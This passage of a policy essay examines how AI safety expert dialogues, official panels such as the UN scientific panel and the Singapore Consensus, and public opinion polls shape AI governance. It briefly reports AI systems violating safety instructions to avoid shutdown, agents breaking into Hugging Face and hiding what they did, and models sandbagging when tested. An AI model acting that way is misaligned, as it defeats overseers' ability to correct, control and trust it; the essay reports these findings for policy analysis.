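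Opponents of SB 53 also quoted the experts. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations accurately cited the working group's warning about thresholds based on a developer's size, and argued that the bill ignored small companies with powerful models, such as DeepSeek. Both sides were making what Boswell called substantiating use of the same report.

IDAIS had at most a small influence on SB 53. Bengio and Gillian Hadfield were among the 24 people who reviewed the working group's draft. Stuart Russell endorsed the bill, saying in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and escape from human control, much of which is also on the Beijing list. But Wiener had introduced SB 1047,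 with similar dangers in mind, a month before the Beijing meeting. These scientists influenced California openly, as reviewers and supporters, and there is no sign that they needed a private dialogue to do so.

### Public letters compared with private dialogues

Many of the same people sign dialogue statements and open letters, so officials who listen to Bengio or Hinton may be responding to either. On 30 May 2023, five months before the first IDAIS meeting, both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as signatories.

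This statement left clearer traces in California than the dialogues did. Six weeks later, the Assembly committee quoted it in full in its analysis of the second Asilomar resolution. The committee cited it again in its 2025 analysis of SB 53 to show that experts worried about losing control of AI. That 29-page analysis draws heavily on the International AI Safety Report but does not mention IDAIS or the Asilomar principles. Part of the reason may be that legislative staff can easily find a famous public letter and quote a single sentence.

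The signatories had not asked for any particular policy, however, so no clause of SB 53 can be matched to a request from them. The committee used the sentence to explain why legislators should worry about AI, and the working group's report to explain what they should do. A dialogue statement is detailed enough to help explain what legislators should do, but in California an earlier bill and an official report already did this.

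In *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI development. They wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown, but did not ask for one now.

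The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, three companies that had no one on the first four IDAIS lists. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Guest and colleagues had seen establishing common knowledge as the main use of a dialogue's published summary, but a public letter with more than a thousand names is probably a better way to do it.

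So far, no policy matches what the letter called for. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September would let them warn each other about accidents, but it would not help either country slow AI development. The two countries had also restarted their talks before the letter appeared, because of alarm over Claude Mythos. Five months is too short to judge an international research effort, and the Trump administration's hostility to global rules is a bigger obstacle than any lack of expert support.

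| Case | Did experts ask first? | Documented path to officials | Specific match | Simpler explanation | Evidence of influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Red lines" at the UN | Yes for limits on capabilities, unclear for the rest | UN events in 2025 | The phrase, but little of the Beijing list | The UN's own earlier work and recent AI incidents | Moderate for the phrase, weak for its content |
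| EU bans on certain uses of AI | No | None needed | No | EU negotiators agreed on them before the Beijing meeting | None |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Partly | Officials attended the Beijing meeting | Four dangers and registration | Chinese legal scholars and the Bletchley summit | Plausible but unproven |
| California's 2018 Asilomar resolution | Yes | Legislators named their source | Exact | None | Conclusive, but the resolution bound nobody |
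| Working group and SB 53 | Mostly no | The governor commissioned the report | Close on disclosure and incident reports | SB 1047, and a weaker bill that companies could accept | Strong for the law's content, uncertain for its passage |
| 2023 extinction statement | Yes | A legislative committee cited it twice | None, since it requested no specific policy | Public alarm about new AI systems | Moderate for attention, weak for policy |
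| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Yes | Addressed to the US government | None so far | Not applicable | Too early to judge |

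## Does an official mandate make expert advice more legitimate?

Governments can respond to the democratic critics by appointing the experts. They have given AI experts a formal role in three ways: an evidence review that began at the Bletchley summit, a research agenda from meetings that Singapore hosted, and a scientific panel at the United Nations. In each case the scientists supply evidence and governments keep the power to decide, so Estlund's objection to rule by experts mostly doesn't apply. Critics can still ask who chose the scientists, who paid them, who had final control over the text, and whether anyone has to respond to it.

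### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley wanted a shared account of what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Bengio chaired the resulting report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. As chair, he had authority over its scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers, according to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), a newsletter article about Bengio's official roles.

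More than 30 people wrote the text, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a full draft to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and the advisory panel that governments and international bodies had nominated. The panel gave technical feedback only, and Bengio and colleagues say the writers used comments "where appropriate". A government's nominee could object to a sentence but had no power to remove it.

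The nominating countries include China but not the United States. American companies and researchers still took part. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed the draft, as did the Ada Lovelace Institute, a frequent critic of the industry.

Britain pays at least part of the report's cost. Its AI Security Institute shared the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, and the British state owns the copyright. In April 2025 the British government announced that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition. Its first stated reason was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as the report's chair. Kahl thought the reasoning was practical because the report needed staff who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. But the government has not published its assessment of possible conflicts of interest, and the arrangement makes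 an international report depend heavily on one country.

The 2026 edition covers less than the 2025 edition, which also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, though it still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio wrote that the change followed extensive consultation and would avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. The narrower scope also resembles the British institute's decision a year earlier to stop working on bias. Nobody has shown that Britain asked for the change, but readers who worry about bias in lending will find less in this report than before, partly because a second official body now exists.

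Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and their mandate does not appear to oblige any government to reply. Officials have still used their report, as Peter Kyle did in his letter to Parliament and the California committee did in its analysis of SB 53. The mandate probably helped, because officials can cite a government-commissioned report without explaining who wrote it. The content also helped, since a long review of evidence gives a legislative analyst much more to quote than a two-page statement.

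### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's exchanges have the narrower purpose of agreeing on what safety researchers should work on. The first took place in April 2025 and the second on 18–19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition of the resulting agenda, which came out in July. They included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, all writing as individuals.

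As organiser, Singapore presumably decided whom to invite, with help from a 14-member steering committee. One member works for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. The agency also shared the secretariat with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, and some of its staff helped coordinate the writing. Singapore's government was therefore more involved in producing the text than Britain's was in producing the Safety Report, although the lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI.

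The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus had three parts. Risk assessment covers tests of what a model can do and forecasts of the harm it might cause. Development covers ways to build systems that do what their designers intended. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adds a fourth part on societal resilience, meaning research that helps society cope when the other three fail. For example, if a model that can attack computers is already public, researchers can still find faster ways to repair hospitals' software.

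Other priorities reflect what had happened in the intervening year:

- Tests that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may hide what it can do.
- Ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that users cannot easily train it back in. The contributors estimated that such models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.
- Ways for people to check safety work that developers have handed over to AI systems.

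The new edition also has a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles for companies that build or use them. For example, "least privilege" means an agent gets access only to the data and tools its task requires, and "interruptibility" means people must be able to stop it while it is running.

Casper and Mindermann report "a high level of expert agreement" on the priorities, but their summary doesn't show how many contributors supported each one. Agreement was probably easier to reach than at an IDAIS meeting because the contributors were asking for research. Casper and Mindermann argue that setting a shared agenda serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". For example, a company can support research on how to delay dangerous releases without delaying its own.

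The Singapore Consensus suggests that its contributors felt this limit. It calls its agenda a scientific consensus rather than a policy document, yet it also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. That is a policy argument, even though it names no law. If it is right, the most useful thing a government could do after reading the paper is strengthen those incentives and that accountability, but the paper does not specify how.

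### How the UN chose its scientists

The UN panel has the strongest formal mandate. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss its findings. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The secretary-general proposed 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel has 19 women and 21 men. No more than two members may share a nationality, and the United States, China and Germany have two each.

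This process gives the panel more input legitimacy than the other bodies, because nearly every government had a chance to vote on its membership. The vote was 117 to 2, with Russia and China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. Newsday reported that an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Trump administration is also absent from the Safety Report's list of nominating governments, so neither official assessment has the formal backing of the country where most frontier developers are based.

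The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as their first co-chairs in March. Four months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report. Its broadest finding was that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The companies being tested design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In the laboratory, some systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

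Other findings concern people whom the dialogues' statements rarely mention. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work.

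The panel left questions open where the evidence conflicts. For example, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel suggested that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

The panel's members also declined to tell governments what to do. At the launch, a reporter asked why they had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving out recommendations made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the United Nations' transcript.

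The panel's text does not always clearly separate description from recommendation. The panel wrote that existing meetings between developers, governments and scientists were too sporadic, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for holding them continuously. This advice is mild, but it comes from a UN body and favours the UN. The panel also wrote that excluded languages and cultures need "proactive investment", which most readers would take as a recommendation to spend money.

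### Does the report establish the panel's independence?

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown it was independent of either states or industry (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They objected that readers had to take the panel's independence on trust, but did not accuse any member of bias.

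They pointed out that governments had appointed the members and that the panel publishes to a political calendar it doesn't control. They also thought it was unclear whether governments could filter its findings. In the report they were criticising, the members state that they "exercised full discretion" over its content, which partly addresses this doubt. The UN has also said that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University only on administration.

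The panel's secretariat is more open to criticism. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates it, and Tucker and colleagues note that this office has its own policy agenda. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote that governments had been unwilling to give the office this job and had hoped to draw on several UN agencies instead. The office was put in charge of coordination anyway, though staff from other agencies contribute.

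The panel named as its donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. It did not publish the amounts or conditions of the donations, or its members' financial interests. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

The UN requires panel members to disclose their interests. Kahl reports that officials assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary, and treats this as a good example for other bodies. But outsiders can't see what the officials found. Tucker and colleagues say that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a committee review them. They want the UN panel to follow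 the agency's model.

Later reporting strengthened their case somewhat. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Published declarations of interest would have let readers judge such ties in July.

The Umeå researchers also objected to how the panel handled disagreement. Its mandate is to document where scientists agree and where they don't, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", without showing which points lack full support. The panel's official mandate did not prevent this weakness, which IDAIS statements share.

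Their remaining criticisms are more debatable. They thought the panel was inconsistent in criticising developers for testing their own models and then relying on developers' benchmark scores. The panel could have labelled such evidence more clearly, but for many models there is no other evidence. They also thought the report gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence, reflecting the interests of well-known members. The report has substantial sections on health, education, human rights and children, so this is partly a matter of taste. Their request that the panel explain how it chose and ranked its topics is reasonable either way.

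Neither the panel nor the UN appears to have replied to the article directly. In a September press release, the panel repeated that its findings are not subject to UN approval. This addresses the worry about states but not the one about money and private interests. The critics and their publisher disclosed ties of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network.

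### What the climate panel does differently

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments far more control. They help to define its questions, review its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists remain responsible for the underlying reports. The comparison with the three AI bodies looks like this:

| | Who appoints the experts | Who pays | Who controls the text | Who must respond |
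| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair chooses the writers, and governments nominate advisers | Britain, at least in part | The writers | Nobody |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore, as organiser | Singapore hosts, and two private organisations supply staff | Lead writers and a steering committee that includes an official | Nobody |
| UN panel | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Three governments and a private fund | The panel | Nobody, though governments discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue |
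| IPCC | A bureau that governments elect | Mainly governments | Scientists write the reports, and governments approve the summary | Governments must agree on the summary but need not act on it |

Line-by-line approval can work like censorship. Suppose the UN panel's summary needed it. The panel rates developers' ability to limit misuse of open-weight models as "almost none". A Chinese delegate might want softer wording, because Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. An American delegate might object to the passage about companies designing their own tests. Each could hold up the summary until the scientists found wording that no delegate objected to.

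In return, the scientists would get a commitment from governments, because a government that has approved a sentence about open-weight models can't easily claim the following year that the science is biased. The United States can make that claim about the UN panel without contradicting itself, since it opposed the panel's membership and approved none of its text.

Countries disagreed over this trade-off when they negotiated the creation of the UN panel. Oweke recalled that developing countries wanted a modest channel through which governments could guide the panel, and that richer countries strongly opposed it. The Assembly then passed a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. During the talks, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could review the panel's report. If the council could add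 comments but not delete anything, governments could record their objections without hiding the panel's findings, though this would not commit them to the findings.

### Speed and candour

An IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years, which would be too slow for AI. The UN panel was very fast for an official body. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half. The UN had expected a full annual report in July, but this one was preliminary, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

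Private dialogues are faster than official panels. The London meeting of IDAIS began ten days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and its statement already dealt with AI that could find weaknesses in every major operating system. The UN panel's report, which also discusses Mythos, came out twelve weeks after the announcement.

The panel may be able to report faster by issuing thematic briefs, which the Assembly allows between annual reports. The first, on 21 September, dealt with the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The members were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions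 and hide what they have done. Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, so the panel loses some rigour by reporting faster.

How a mandate affects candour is harder to judge. Ressa called the July report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different fields had to agree on it and the most disputed claims needed the most evidence. On biological weapons, for example, the London signatories had cited AI's results on biology tests as grounds for urgent action. The UN panel agreed that AI was lowering the expertise needed, but wrote that the actual extent of the danger "remain[s] poorly understood". Both can be true, since success on a test of laboratory knowledge doesn't show that a novice could start a pandemic. But the panel's wording is more cautious, and an official who read only that would feel less urgency.

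Yet the September brief was as blunt as anything IDAIS has published. Its press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A recent, well-documented incident seems to have made it easier for the members to agree on strong language. So scientists with a mandate can still state facts bluntly, but they can't make requests, which make up most of the IDAIS statements.

A mandate can also rule out whole subjects. The Assembly restricted the panel to non-military uses of AI, and the panel took this to exclude the military aspects of chemical and biological risks. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue therefore could not have happened under this mandate. If governments relied only on official panels, nobody would be preparing scientific advice for them on AI in nuclear command systems.

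### Options without a choice

Bengio and Alondra Nelson have proposed a compromise in which scientists set out policy options without choosing among them. Nelson, a social scientist and senior adviser to the Safety Report, co-wrote the 2023 article that criticised AI safety's technical agenda as too narrow.

A list of policy options could add to what the UN panel says about open-weight models. The panel describes their benefits, such as crop forecasts that developers in poorer countries build on them, and their main danger, that nobody can recall a model after release. A minister who reads this learns that there is a trade-off but not what to do about it. The list might include free release, release after a delay so that defenders can repair weaknesses, and a ban on releasing models above some level of capability. Experts would estimate how many attacks each option might prevent and how much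 it would harm local developers, and say how sure they were. Kenya and the United States could then reasonably choose different options.

The proposal fits Christiano's division of labour between citizens and experts. In an emergency, when officials have little time to devise policies, it would also be more useful than findings alone. It resembles what Haas thought experts do for confused officials, except that the experts would not take the last step of recommending a policy.

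An expert panel may struggle to decide which policy options to list. If the scientists leave out a halt to training the most advanced models because they think no government would accept it, they make a political judgement and hide it from the reader. If they include a halt, companies will accuse them of promoting one. A panel can reduce the problem by letting legislators, unions and other groups add options for the experts to assess. It would also need more economists and lawyers, because estimating the cost of a licensing law takes different expertise from understanding how a model might escape control.

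Members of the UN panel do not fully agree on how far their advice should go. At the launch, Ressa said that they provide "the evidence and the options", while Bengio stressed keeping facts cleanly separate from preferences. The July report lists possible responses to some problems, including incident reporting and national safety institutes. But it rarely compares their costs or explains what each would achieve, so a government could not use it to choose between them.

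### The same scientists in several bodies

All four founders of IDAIS have roles in official bodies. Bengio chaired the Safety Report, and the other three, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were among its senior advisers, as was Hinton. The four founders also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, together with Max Tegmark and Xue Lan, who have signed IDAIS statements. At least six of the committee's 14 members therefore have ties to IDAIS.

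The writers also overlap, which may matter more. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, was in the Safety Report's writing group. Sören Mindermann, another lead writer, had been Bengio's scientific adviser on the Safety Report. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI worked on both. The London statement and the Singapore Consensus came out of meetings a month apart, and both call for DNA screening and for removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, which is not surprising with so many people in common.

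The UN panel is more separate. Bengio is the only IDAIS founder on it, and most of its members come from fields and countries barely represented in the dialogues. One of them, Sonia Livingstone, had criticised the ITU's commission for neglecting civil society. Some links remain. Panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir also advised the Safety Report, Leslie Teo contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and Mila says several people from its community helped produce the panel's report.

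The panel also takes some of its evidence from the Safety Report. It cites that report for the claim that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before they have good evidence or wait until it may be too late. Citing a large recent review is normal, but the panel's report does not independently confirm the earlier one on these points.

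There are innocent reasons why governments keep appointing Bengio. Few scientists combine his reputation with a willingness to spend years on committees, and governments want names that other governments will recognise. Kahl also raises the less comfortable possibility that each appointment makes the next more likely. When Britain chose Bengio to chair the Safety Report, its announcement cited his place on a UN advisory board as a qualification. Outsiders cannot tell whether several governments independently judged him the best candidate or the later ones followed the first.

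Bengio's roles can also affect each other. In July 2025 he joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund that the British AI Security Institute runs. The fund later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded, for a project he leads. The government told the House of Lords that the board plays no part in choosing grants, which removes the most obvious conflict. The government did not answer a question about what interests the board's members had declared. Kahl does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing, but argues that each institution should check how an expert's other roles affect the job it is offering.

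Rotating the chairs would also help. The UN panel's members elect their own chairs, and the UN describes Bengio and Ressa as the first, so the panel can change its leadership without waiting for any government to act.

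## What the public wants and whether citizens' panels can supply it

An official mandate doesn't guarantee that scientists work on the problems that worry the public. Critics who object on democratic grounds think experts and the public have different priorities. Polls can test part of that claim, because in 2026 pollsters asked Americans about several topics that the dialogues also discussed.

### American opinion in 2026

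Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties said "too quickly", though the share was higher among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%).

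Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same thing in February, with 63% choosing "too quickly". Another 19% thought the pace was about right, and Pew also recorded "not sure" answers (16%). The main figure therefore doesn't seem to depend much on which answers people were offered.

Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which gives the widely reported 73%. But the question was about what AI "could potentially" do, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned. The figure therefore doesn't show that most Americans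 expect a catastrophe.

News about rogue AI agents may also have raised the figure, but it doesn't explain Americans' general pessimism, which was about as high in March. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, compared with 55% when Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults that month.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with different questions, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser left out polls of people who sign up to take surveys, because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

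Roser left out panels like YouGov's, but YouGov has tracked one question for longer. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups have seen the same technology improve, so party politics probably explains some of the difference. President Trump opposes slowing AI down. If voters take their cue from politicians, the polls a government follows may partly reflect its own position.

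### Where the public and the scientists agree

The public supports much of what the dialogues have requested. The Oxford signatories asked for independent audits in 2023, and Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI developers to be required to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported from the same poll that 81% thought safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

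The London statement's focus on misuse also matches public opinion. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

Fewer Americans support stopping AI development than slowing it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Venice proposal to halt work on the most capable models until experts approve a safety case is closer to the minority position, though it would let most AI development continue.

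The public and the dialogues differ most on issues the dialogues leave out. The IDAIS statements make no requests about employment, but Americans were about as likely to rate protecting workers as highly important as they were to rate human control that way. Most also gave that rating to limiting environmental harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 7 in 10 expected AI to cut jobs. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March, 41% of those with jobs were worried about losing work or hours because of AI.

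Experts and the public can have different concerns about data centres. The Oxford signatories wanted governments to monitor large ones because developers train dangerous models there. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% were in favour, at a time when many communities were worried about energy costs.

None of this shows that Americans would put jobs ahead of preventing a catastrophe, because AP-NORC asked people to rate each priority separately, and they could call all of them very important. To learn which comes first, a pollster would have to make people choose, for instance by asking whether the government should spend its next billion dollars on retraining workers or on testing AI models. The critics are right that the scientists' agenda is narrower than the public's, but the polls don't support the stronger claim that ordinary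 people think extreme risks are a distraction.

The public may be closer to the IDAIS scientists than to the AI profession as a whole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes wide gaps between AI experts and the public over employment, the economy and healthcare. Scientists who attend safety dialogues are presumably more worried than the average expert.

Americans also have little faith in the people who would normally decide. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than favored either party. The public wants someone independent, but the polls don't show whether people would prefer scientists or other citizens.

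### Other countries feel differently

Gallup and Microsoft polled adults in 37 countries and found that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The United States was one of the three exceptions, along with Egypt and Palestine (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell 2026), describes high levels of worry in Western countries.

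Diego-Rosell told Gault that people under a lot of stress may let it affect their answers about AI, and that the survey couldn't separate the two. It also couldn't show whether using AI leads people to trust it or trusting it leads them to use it. Microsoft sells AI, which is a reason to check the results against other surveys, and these support them only partly. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found excitement and nervousness almost equally common, often in the same people. Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports a 37-country survey that found pessimism about jobs and inequality, which people can feel even if they like using AI themselves.

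These surveys weaken the claim that "the public" wants AI to slow down. The evidence for it comes mainly from one country, but IDAIS is asking for worldwide rules.

### Who wrote to the United Nations

The six-month consultation before the UN's Global Dialogue drew more than 1,500 submissions and is the nearest thing to a worldwide request for views. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Brookings reports that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

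The submissions came from governments and from the stakeholders the UN invites to such meetings: companies, civil society, academics and technical specialists. To take part, an organisation had to know about the consultation, have someone free to write a submission, and think it worth the effort. Groups that work on AI safety meet these conditions more easily than a farmers' association in Malawi. The ranking shows what organised and interested groups wanted, and a random sample of the world's people might have answered quite differently.

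If most people outside the West feel positive about AI, a government that asks for help in using it may represent its citizens better than an advocacy group that asks for safeguards. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that governments are ignoring a worried public. The submissions and polls cannot settle which represents the public better, because Gallup asked people how they felt about AI, not what governments should do first.

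The Global Dialogue, where others can respond to the experts on the UN's scientific panel, also has a less secure future than the panel itself. Participants in the Brookings forum noted that the panel has a three-year term, while the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more meeting, in May 2027.

### Three governments ask for comments

National consultations have had similar problems. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three of them, using the comments each government published or summarised.

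| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | AI models with openly available weights | A draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | A discussion paper on responsible AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% | Individuals, 36% of published responses |
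| Evidence that comments changed policy | None that the government specified | A general statement that comments had improved the text | A published response linking some concerns to actions |

The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most people answered only a few, and some seemed confused. Officials had announced the consultation mainly in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal, so most of those who heard about it already followed the subject. About a third of the individual respondents were anonymous, and they strongly favoured open models. Their view is almost the opposite of the London statement's caution about open weights, and it may reflect the readership of official notices more than American public opinion.

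Colombia's ministry gave people just over a week to comment on its draft roadmap. It didn't attach the draft to its call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The final roadmap came out six days after the deadline with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical staff had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones, but the roadmap doesn't identify any changes.

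Australia put more effort into its consultation. Besides taking written submissions, officials held 12 roundtables and online meetings with a total attendance of 549. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, so Australians had a recent example of what could go wrong. In January 2024, the government published a response that linked particular concerns to particular measures.

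Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was truly "responsive". That seems fair for the United States and Colombia but a little harsh on Australia. Still, the Australian public had asked for oversight, but the main measure they could trace to the comments was a temporary group of experts to design rules for AI. The group's work ended that September.

They also complained that less than 1% of each population took part. In the United States, 1% would be more than three million comments, too many for any agency to read properly, and the writers would still be volunteers. AP-NORC's survey of 2,140 randomly chosen adults is a better guide to American opinion than comments from three million volunteers would be. A written consultation is more useful for finding arguments and practical problems that officials have missed, and should be judged by how well it does so.

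### Citizens' panels on AI

A citizens' panel is meant to show what ordinary people would think about a subject if they had time to learn about it. Polls record what people think before they have studied the subject, and consultations record the views of people with an interest in it. Organisers choose panel members by lottery, usually adjusting the result so that age, sex, education and region roughly match the population. The members question experts, discuss the evidence and write recommendations.

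Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the open letter to Rishi Sunak about the Bletchley summit, organised the People's Panel on AI in the week of the summit. Its 11 members, chosen by lottery, followed the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London, and then wrote their recommendations. They wanted a global governing body for AI that included citizens as well as governments and impartial experts. For the UK, they asked for a system that gave citizens a central role in decisions, training to help everyone understand AI, and support for people whose jobs AI changed.

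The international body the panel proposed partly resembles the one the Venice signatories proposed a year later. The IDAIS requests do not include training or job support, which fits the pattern in the polls. The British government had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to respond to it.

A panel of 11 is also very small. If 10% of the public hold some view, there is a 31% chance that nobody in a random group of 11 holds it (0.9¹¹). In a group of 60, the chance is 0.2%. In 2024, Belgium's government sponsored a 60-person panel on AI, which met over three weekends during the country's presidency of the EU Council, but its advice came too late to affect the main terms of the EU's AI Act.

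In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a larger forum on AI agents, with about 500 people from the United States and India. It used deliberative polling, in which a sample of people answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and answer the questionnaire again. Participants were broadly happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wanted safeguards, such as human approval, where money or health was at stake. Meta and Microsoft were among the partners. Companies can act on such advice faster than a legislature can, but they are not obliged to, and a sponsor has some influence over which questions people discuss.

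The organisers of any citizens' panel can sway its conclusions, because they choose the topic, write the briefing and invite the witnesses, much as a convener does for an expert dialogue. A panel that hears only from researchers who fear losing control of AI will probably come to share that fear. Letting members call their own witnesses helps, though people new to a subject may not know whom to ask for.

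### Cost, speed and uptake

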